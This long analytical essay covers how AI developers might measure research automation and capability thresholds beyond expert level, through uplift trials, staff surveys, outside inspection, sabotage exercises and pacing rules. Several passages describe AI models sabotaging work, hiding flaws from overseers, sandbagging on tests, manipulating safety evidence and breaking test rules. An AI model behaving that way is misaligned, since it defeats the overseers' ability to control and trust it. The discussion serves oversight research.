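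Another approach is to follow the same people as they start using AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people can't explain the rise, since the employees were the same. But they were also gaining experience, and they may have adopted the tools when they had work that suited them.

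### When nobody works without AI

All of these methods compare people working with AI to the same people working without it. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it. METR's participants were already reluctant to do so when the average time saving still looked small, and one compared working unaided to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

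A trial also takes more labor as uplift rises. Suppose researchers do 20 projects without AI, each of which would take one person a month with AI. At an uplift of 2, those projects take 40 person-months, and at an uplift of 10 they take 200.

METR has suggested taking AI away from some survey respondents for a month, to see how much they would accept in return. This could also show how much their work suffers, but it would probably exaggerate what AI adds, because they would lose AI while working in a company organised around it. A company that had always worked without AI would have hired different people and organised their work differently.

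Developers could instead compare today's output with their own records from before AI, as Kwa does with code. That baseline will always be available. But a research team in 2029 will be working on different problems with many more chips, so any difference in output will reflect everything else that has changed as well as the effect of AI.

A more basic problem is that uplift measures people and AI together. Suppose a company requires its researchers to check every result, and checking takes 10% of the time that a project used to take. They can finish at most ten times as many projects, whether the AI is just good enough to do the rest or far better than any human. If the company drops the requirement, the number of projects per hour of human work has no limit with either AI, so uplift goes from 10 to infinity without any change in the AI.

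Anthropic may be close to such a choice. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. If the agents produced twice as much, reading it all would take the entire week.

Measuring output per company instead of per hour of human work would avoid infinite uplift when human hours fall to zero. If an AI does everything a 50-person team used to do at the same pace, uplift is 1, and if it works 100 times as fast, uplift is 100. But calculating uplift still requires knowing how much the original team would have produced. If the team could never have done the research at any speed, serial labour acceleration is undefined.

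### Comparing each AI with the one before

A developer could compare people who use its newest model with people who use the previous one, instead of with people who work without AI. Suppose the first model makes a team 1.5 times as productive as it was without AI, the second makes it twice as productive as the first did, and the third makes it three times as productive as the second did. The third model's total uplift is then 1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9. A project that takes a team one month with the third model would take nine months without AI, but the comparison team would need only three months because it would use the second model.

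This uses the same principle as chess ratings, and people would probably object less to working with last year's AI than with none. However, errors compound. If each of the three comparisons were 25% too high, the combined estimate would be 17.6 instead of 9. Each comparison also has to use the same tasks for both models, so testers have to decide whether to choose tasks that suit the old model or the new one.

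This also would not stop the human share of the work from shrinking. Once the newest model can run a project by itself, the developer can no longer compare two teams of people. The developer can compare only the models' own research ability, as TasteVal does, and only on projects whose results it can score.

### Setting a threshold on uplift

Developers could use successive comparisons to measure uplift somewhat above its present level, as long as people still do part of the work. Without such comparisons, they have to rely mainly on opinions, which differ severalfold even at present levels of uplift. For a threshold set at an uplift of 100, developers would have no usable unaided team for comparison.

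Uplift is more closely tied to risk than a score on a research test is, because it concerns the speed-up that worries developers. But how much a given uplift speeds up progress also depends on how much research relies on labour. If a developer set a threshold at ten times the labour, overall progress could be about 2.1 times as fast, using Cotra's equal weights and assuming that algorithms provided half of progress before the uplift. If labour had a weight of only 0.3, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

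The main advantage of surveys is speed. A company could repeat one every month and notice a change before it had trained the next model. Trials take much longer. METR's second trial had been running for about six months when METR published its warning about the results. A developer could act on survey results first and correct them later with a trial, if it could still find people to take part in one.

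Outsiders would have trouble checking staff's answers, since the most relevant research is secret, but an independent organisation could at least ask the questions. METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies and to ask the same people again over time. Comparing their answers would show whether reported uplift was rising quickly as models became more capable, even if everyone exaggerated it by the same factor. However, this would work only while the people answering still knew what research was like without AI.

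## Full substitution, staff judgement and outside inspection

Uplift compares researchers with AI to researchers without it, so it no longer applies once AI can do the research without them. Anthropic's policy covers that case with another criterion for automated research, besides the doubled rate of progress. Its models meet this criterion if they could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".

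Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each. Its models would cross the threshold if they could do all of the researchers' work for $5 billion a year or less, regardless of their test scores.

### The last comparison with staff

Full substitution is easy to understand, but its cost limit has odd effects. If the models could do the work for $6 billion, a 17% fall in the price of computing would bring them to the threshold without making them any more capable. The threshold also changes with the staff. If AI takes over most of the work and the company keeps only 20 senior people, at $5 million each, the models must then replace the company's 20 best people for at most $500 million. A developer could avoid this second problem by comparing its models with the staff it had on a fixed date. OpenAI does this for High, the lower of its two levels, by using its researchers'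 work in 2024 as the baseline. A model reaches High if it helps them as much as a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher would.

It is much easier to show that models can't replace the staff than to show that they can. Failure at one essential job rules out full substitution, but to confirm full substitution the developer would have to check every job.

A developer could first try replacing staff with AI in part of the company. Suppose it picks 5 of its 50 research teams at random, gives their projects to AI for three months, and finds that the AI does all five teams' work well. Even if AI could not do the work of 21 of the 50 teams, there would be a 5.6% chance that the sample included none of them. Three months may also be too short to reveal a bad choice of research direction. The surest test is to replace everyone and wait, but a developer needs to know whether it has crossed a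 threshold before it does that.

Other thresholds and milestones also compare AI with people in particular jobs. Anthropic previously had a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

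This series of jobs ends with the whole research staff. A developer could go a little further by changing the cost limit, for example to a hundredth of what the staff cost, or by requiring the models to work ten times as fast. But if two models can both do every job in the company, comparing them with staff does not show which has better ideas.

### From test scores to a staff survey

Anthropic faced an easier version of this question when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains why Anthropic's automated tests could no longer answer that question.

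One set of tests used scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. Its designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In another test, the model had to speed up low-level code. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with new supporting tools. With the standard tools it achieved less than half that, so if Anthropic had run only the standard version, it would have concluded that the model fell short of the 300-fold threshold.

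Yet Opus 4.6 narrowly failed a test for a lower level of autonomy. It solved an average of 21.24 of 45 software problems that take an engineer more than an hour, and Anthropic required more than half. Passing the research tests therefore didn't show that the model could do a researcher's job. Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests no longer helped rule this out, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

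The survey asked whether better tools were more than 50% likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic included people who were not heavy users of its models, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate.

Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then counted none of the 16 as believing the model met the threshold.

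Staff said that, with some help, Opus 4.6 sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in less than a day. But they also said it could not manage such tasks by itself, struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and often missed simple solutions. These weaknesses are specific enough to check for in the next model.

Anthropic admitted that the model was in a "gray zone" and that it did not know how far away the threshold was. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, written to the standard its policy set for models above the threshold. This made the decision less dependent on the survey. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that Anthropic had based the release on a staff survey. He still thought the release was correct and that other companies had worse systems.

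### METR's objections

Anthropic used the same survey in its February risk report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with that rating but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

One of METR's main objections was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher at 40% or at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge how much a model they had not used for long might improve with better tools.

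METR regarded the small sample as a minor weakness. Even if the 16 were a random sample and nobody had changed their answer, zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of the staff believing that the model met the threshold. A larger survey would measure the staff's beliefs more precisely, but those beliefs could still all be wrong.

METR thought two parts of the survey's wording might also encourage staff to understate what the model could do. The survey began by telling them that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and a label above the most important question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

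Anthropic's follow-up could have had a similar effect, because the company contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR did find one clear error. Anthropic told it privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so the risk report was wrong to claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR left this objection out of the second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also expected Anthropic to make clear that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements in tools. Neither change would answer METR's criticisms of the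 survey itself, which remain in the second version.

The most important objection for higher thresholds is that the survey left out how much AI could speed up research without replacing the staff. AI could write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. METR thought this could make AI progress massively faster. Anthropic had much less evidence about the speed of progress than about replacement. In its February report, it estimated with low confidence that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. METR recommended tracking how quickly algorithms became more efficient and how much the company spent on research. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become almost twice as fast, although it thought that even Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

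METR accepted the low rating for Opus 4.6 partly because of its own tests. It also noted that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Developers won't have evidence from public use for a model they use only internally, or when they must decide on precautions before release.

A better survey would help with models near the level of the staff. Above that level, it would saturate as a test does, because once all the staff agree that a model could replace them, they will presumably give the same answer about every stronger model. They could instead compare each model with the one before, but they might not notice how much several small improvements add up to. Anthropic's system card warns of this "frog-boiling effect" in its biology tests. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's threshold decisions still came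 down to "vibes", although he thought they were usually good.

### Signs of automation inside a company

A developer can also look at how its research has changed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and whether people still understand and control it. They are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

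The table covers eight of these measures. The last column considers what each would show once a company's AI was better than its experts.

| Measure | What the company records | Once AI is better than the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, and on directing or checking AI | Stops changing when people no longer do research |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Stops changing when few or none are left |
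| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Approaches 100% |
| Major decisions | How often people adopt AI recommendations with little change | Approaches 100% |
| Defects | Share of AI output with faults, by type of human review | People may miss more of the faults |
| Compute use | How much computing power goes to AI working inside the company | Still shows how much work AI does, but not how good it is |
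| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Still shows which decisions people have kept |
| Sabotage exercises | Share of deliberate sabotage that overseers catch | Still shows whether oversight works |

The first four measure how much of the research still depends on people, so they approach their limits as AI takes over. Suppose a company spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, so its capital share is 90%. Doubling its computing raises the share to 95%, and doubling it again raises the share only to 97%. One such measure, the share of code written by AI, is already close to its limit at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. That figure can rise by less than 20 points, however much Claude improves.

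Small changes near full automation can matter a great deal, because the remaining human work is the bottleneck. Going from 95% to 99% automation raises the maximum possible speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck could dramatically speed up AI progress while barely changing these measures.

Some of the measures are also ambiguous before AI reaches that point. Headcount may rise at first, because people become more valuable while a few essential jobs still require them. The capital share can rise because chips become more expensive. A lower defect rate could mean that AI makes fewer mistakes, or that its mistakes have become harder to find.

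In a sabotage exercise, a tester tells a model to damage an experiment or hide a flaw in some code, and then checks whether the company's safeguards catch it. Unusually, the tester doesn't need to be a better researcher than the model, because the tester gave the instruction and has a record of what the model changed. The result also bears directly on risk. If the overseers catch 190 out of 200 attempts by one model but only 120 out of 200 by the next, the company has less control over its research when it uses the second model.

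A developer could require stronger precautions whenever overseers caught fewer than, say, 90% of the sabotage attempts in these exercises. This threshold would be based on oversight rather than ability, so it would still work with models that were better than any expert, as long as the exercises resembled real research. The exercises would not show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to. Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, which would make the overseers look better than they are.

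METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends that outside assessments include a similar question: whether a developer's AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them.

Permission lists are easier to produce, since a company that gives AI agents access to its systems must already decide what they may do. A developer could require more precautions before letting AI start a large training run without human approval. But the written rules may differ from practice. For example, a list may require human approval, but that approval has little effect if a manager approves 500 requests a day without reading them.

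Many of these measures also lag behind the changes they are supposed to detect, because a company's time records and spending change only after it has handed work over to AI. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and, to avoid government intervention, could understate how much they had automated. Chan and colleagues therefore want independent organisations to check the results or collect some of the data.

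### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside inspectors gained more access and independence during 2026. METR reviewed the February risk report using documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. In June, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, but METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish.

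In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could no longer veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

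Inspectors can find errors that readers of a public report would miss. METR learned about the missing survey answer only through private correspondence with Anthropic. Later in the year, access to an unredacted risk report let METR compare Anthropic's public account of its acceleration with the private figures.

Access also helps when a developer is honest but mistaken. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. An inspector who could test the filters might have found the gap, while one who relied on the company's own description of its safeguards would not have.

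Anthropic's policy sets fairly strict rules for formal outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must have experience with tests of dangerous abilities. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Their reviews must cover the company's reasoning and whether its redactions were justified. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took eleven weeks and still left a wide range of estimates.

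The Trust can also ask for an outside review when the policy does not require one. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done this for the August risk report and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

Better access helps outside inspectors check a developer's evidence, but it doesn't make them better researchers than the AI. If a model recommends a research direction for reasons that human experts can't follow, an inspector will have as much trouble judging the recommendation as any other expert. The inspector could confirm that the model made the recommendation, that the developer's scientists saw it, and that nobody altered the records, but couldn't confirm that the recommendation was right.

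An AI may also produce more work than inspectors can read. Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 changes to its code each week, one in every 1,000 contains a dangerous flaw, and inspectors read 100 changes chosen at random. If they recognise every flaw they see, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one that week. If the flaws are subtle and they recognise only half, the chance falls to 5%. Hiring ten times as many inspectors would raise that 5% to about 39%, but would not help them find flaws that no human expert could recognise.

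Inspectors could still check things that don't require understanding the research, such as how much computing power the AI uses, what it may do without approval, and how often overseers catch sabotage. For these checks, they need access to the company's systems and the freedom to publish their findings more than unusual scientific ability.

Outside inspectors would need help from AI to check the research itself. Anthropic has already used Claude to look for faults in its tests of Opus 4.6, and Claude found that the model had broken the rules in two parts of the code-speed test. People could confirm this finding because they had caught the same problem in the previous model by reading the records by hand. They could not confirm a fault that only an AI could find.

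Anthropic expects this problem to arise at its threshold for automated research, where AI might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate the evidence. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, which would be less likely to conceal problems in the model under inspection. However, the other developer's model would have to be about as capable, and the inspectors would need a reason to trust it that did not depend on understanding its work.

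## Whether thresholds above the expert level are needed

Tests, surveys and inspections all have trouble showing how far a model is beyond the best researchers, but this matters only if somebody needs to know. A bridge with a 10-tonne limit needs a scale that works up to just over 10 tonnes, because its keeper turns away both a 50-tonne lorry and a 500-tonne one. Similarly, someone could accept the argument against higher capability thresholds and still think that safety does not depend on them.

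A developer could apply its strictest precautions to every system at or above the highest existing threshold. Regulators could instead require developers to show that a system is safe, whatever its ability. Or they could restrict something other than ability, such as how soon a company may use a new model in its own research.

### One threshold with the strictest precautions

Developers who stopped permanently at the expert level would need no higher threshold. The critics of OpenAI who would halt development at a two-month time horizon come close to proposing a permanent stop. But whoever lifts a temporary halt must decide how much further developers may go.

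Existing frameworks mostly call for better protection rather than a permanent halt, and protection can be strengthened in steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers promise security against more sophisticated thieves as their models' abilities become more concerning. For automated research, Anthropic expects the industry to need security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. The fifth level is for top-priority attacks by the most capable states, so developers could still tighten security for stronger models.

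A developer could adopt the fifth level as soon as its models reached the expert level. That would be expensive, which would give the developer one more reason to conclude that its models had not reached the expert level.

Strict precautions can also stop working as models improve. Suppose a company checks its AI agents' work and shuts a model down the first time it catches the model in sabotage. If overseers catch a share c of the attempts, the average number that succeed before the first catch is:

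successful attempts = (1 − c) / c

The average is about 0.05 at a catch rate of 95%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 10%. The company's written rules are the same in all three cases, but they protect the company much less from a model that is better at hiding what it does.

Models could move through this range quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years of unaided human work. They expect work with the superhuman researcher to go 25 times as fast, which would shorten this to about nine months. At that speed, their full range of estimates runs from five weeks to 15 years. A summary of a talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, suggests that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI can fully automate AI research, perhaps just as extremely dangerous abilities appear. It lists several bottlenecks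 that might prevent this, such as the need to retrain models from scratch, but treats none of them as decisive.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes two thresholds for automated research, each with its own threat models and recommendations. It distinguishes the risks of handing research over to AI from the risks of the rapid progress that could follow.

Sabotage exercises measure c directly, so the company can learn that its checks are failing without measuring its model's ability. One capability threshold, followed by regular tests of the precautions themselves, could therefore serve much of the purpose of a series of higher thresholds. But a company can only test for the kinds of failure it has thought of. Exercises with faulty code, for example, would not show whether a model could persuade a manager to give it more access.

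### From safety levels to safety arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic planned its precautions around AI Safety Levels, each with specific requirements. It still uses these levels to describe its current protections. For future models, it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

Anthropic says it avoids fixed lists because it can't yet specify which precautions future models will need, and because it found that listing them in advance was "overly rigid". For example, a list could still require a particular kind of filter after attackers had learned to get around it or someone had found a better one.

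The same revision separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful company stopped alone, companies with weaker protections would set the pace of development. That argument is a reason to change who has to act, and it would apply equally to a policy with fixed safety levels.

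At the threshold for automated research, a developer following the recommendations would have to argue that:

- no users or thieves, including teams backed by the most powerful states, become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with its models
- malicious employees can't do so either, even with the highest level of access
- the models themselves have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

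Controls on employees would have to cover everyone up to the chief executive.

Sometimes a developer can make such an argument without knowing how capable the system is. Suppose an AI can only submit formal proofs to a simple checking program, and people see only whether each proof passed. Even if the AI were far better than any mathematician, a wrong proof would still fail. The argument depends mainly on the checker having no faults and the AI having no other way to affect anything.

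An AI researcher has to write code, run experiments and recommend what to do next, so it has many ways to cause harm. Anthropic's suggested argument for AI with this much access includes limits on what it can reach, monitoring, and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people. It also includes capability assessments showing that the AI can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage nobody notices. The developer is then again trying to establish an upper bound on what the AI can do, which is hard once the AI is better than the experts testing it.

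Evidence about how a model tends to behave has limits too. If a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no sabotage, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. A company that gives the model a million tasks a week could still face up to about 300 acts of sabotage in that time. That bound holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work, and Anthropic expects AI to become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

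By then, AI may also have produced much of the evidence, which is why Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" at this threshold. Suppose a safety argument rests on three checks, each with a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If one AI carried out all three and would hide the problem either in all of them or in none, the chance is 10%, and a fourth check by the same AI would not lower it.

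A developer could keep some of the evidence out of the AI's reach, for example by having people run a sample of the tests on separate computers. But those tests would not show how a much more capable model behaves in situations they did not cover.

Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about its own models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

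If Anthropic can't make a strong argument for safety, it has promised to delay its work under only two conditions. The first is that it has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions or wait until it can. Otherwise, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so neither condition will be easy to meet.

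A safety argument doesn't need a numbered series of higher thresholds, but a developer needs to know when an old argument no longer covers a new model. The obvious sign is that the new model is much more capable. Anthropic already has a rule that it must publish a new analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

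Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed restricting how companies use new models. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He published a more detailed plan on November 30, twenty days after Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

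*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks it is unachievable, would deny people large benefits, and could let authoritarian states build the technology first.

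Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would cover a lot of ordinary work. At the other extreme, an AI could build its successor, which builds the next, without people understanding any of it. His speed limit would draw the line by making companies wait before they use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

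Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

Waiting to use a new model usually delays research by less than the length of the wait, because the company can keep using its older models. Suppose the next generation would take people 12 months to develop without AI. The company's existing model makes research twice as fast, and its new one would make it three times as fast. Without a wait, the next generation takes 4 months. With a 90-day wait, the company does half the work in the first 3 months and the other half in the next 2, for a total of 5 months.

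The table extends this example, using 30-day months. Its last column shows the maximum number of models a company could add in a year if each one had to help build the next.

| Wait | Delay if the new model triples the pace | Delay if it makes research 10 times as fast | Most models per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 48 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 72 days | 4 |

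The rule therefore slows a company most when its new model is a large improvement on the old one, which is when people have the most to learn about it. It doesn't require anyone to compare the model with a human expert. But it limits only how often a company can move to a new model, so each model can still be any amount better than the last.

### What counts as much stronger?

Someone still has to decide which models have to wait. Suppose the rule covers any model that scores at least 10 points above the previous one on a capabilities index. A company could develop five models, each 8 points better than the last, and gain 40 points without ever waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait. The second of the five would then be 16 points ahead and have to wait.

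A rule that only requires regulators to compare one model with another is easier to define than a threshold for superintelligence. Evaluators can make that comparison above the expert level if their tests are hard enough, but the result depends on which abilities they compare. A rule based on Anthropic's index would have let the company use Model 2 in its research immediately, because Model 2 scored only slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the index, even though it did much better on the test of whether a model can substitute for researchers.

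Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use a different measure, perplexity, to compare their models and agree on shared safety standards, and publishes some of OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next piece of text. If that probability rises from 20% to 25%, perplexity falls from 5 to 4. Companies would need to test their models on the same text, which the models must not have seen in training, and allow for differences in how each model divides text into pieces.

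Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity applies to a base model, meaning a model after its initial training. Companies then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which could make it much better at research without changing the base model's perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes a METR commenter who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it was much better than compute alone because it also reflects more efficient use of compute.

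The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the model is a poor target for regulation because a system's abilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A company could finish the 90-day wait and then use new tools to double what the model can do. To catch that, regulators would have to test the whole system and repeat the tests when it changed.

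### Limits on training compute

Regulators could avoid having to test a model's ability by limiting the computing power a company uses to train it. They could check compliance from records of chips and electricity, and the limit would mean the same thing above the expert level as below it.

A fixed limit on training compute would restrict ability less each year, and automated research would weaken it faster just when it mattered most. Suppose no training run may exceed 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then after two years a run at the limit can achieve what would originally have taken nine times as much compute. At the 27-fold yearly gain that a doubled rate of progress would require, it can achieve what would have taken 27 times as much after only one year.

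The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, adds that developers can pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller one with far less compute. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer questions, which a limit on training compute would not cover. Two equally capable models could therefore face different rules, and companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk could have to pay for audits and reports. Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they would then need to measure the improvement.

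### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic announced two delays on November 30, and some headlines conflated them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Parekh adds that the pause will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

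Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

Pausing a model's release does little to limit automated research, because the company can keep using the model internally. The training delay slows research directly, but by less than six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing, and that Amodei expects them to recover some, "but far from all", of the lost time.

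Anthropic is using the delay to make its models harder to steal and to improve their training data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. This makes the delay more useful than simply waiting. But Anthropic has not announced a measurable standard for ending the delay, so outsiders will have to take the company's word that it has made enough progress.

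More detailed rules may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it hasn't.

### Too strict or too weak?

A fixed wait is the same length for every model it covers. Suppose one new model is better mainly at mathematics, and another is much better at hiding its actions from overseers. If safety researchers need ten days to study the first and a year to study the second, a 90-day wait is too long for the first and too short for the second. An agency could extend the wait for the second model, but it would need evidence of the danger to justify it.

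Some people doubt that the danger justifies special rules at all. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called the fears "a panic" in September, before Amodei proposed the waiting period. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't see the cause for concern, because AI would keep progressing, perhaps faster, without becoming a "game changer". Anyone who agrees will see even a month's delay as a waste. The doubling of Anthropic's pace since then makes Giansiracusa's view harder to hold, but it doesn't show that progress will run out of control.

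Other critics think the danger is so great that no wait of a fixed length would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic could lose control of its AI after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would postpone this by 84 days, even if no research took place during them. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law, would postpone it by 360 to 540 days. If older models kept helping with research, as in the example where the new model triples the pace, the delays would be a third as long. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

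Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors. With a ban, lawmakers would not have to decide how long to wait, but they would still have to decide which uses of AI in research it covered.

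In addition to the waiting period, Amodei's plan would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. If the highest threshold were the expert level, an agency could still demand a safety argument for every model above it. But to require more of a model far above that level than of one just past it, the agency would need either a higher threshold or evidence that the existing precautions no longer worked.
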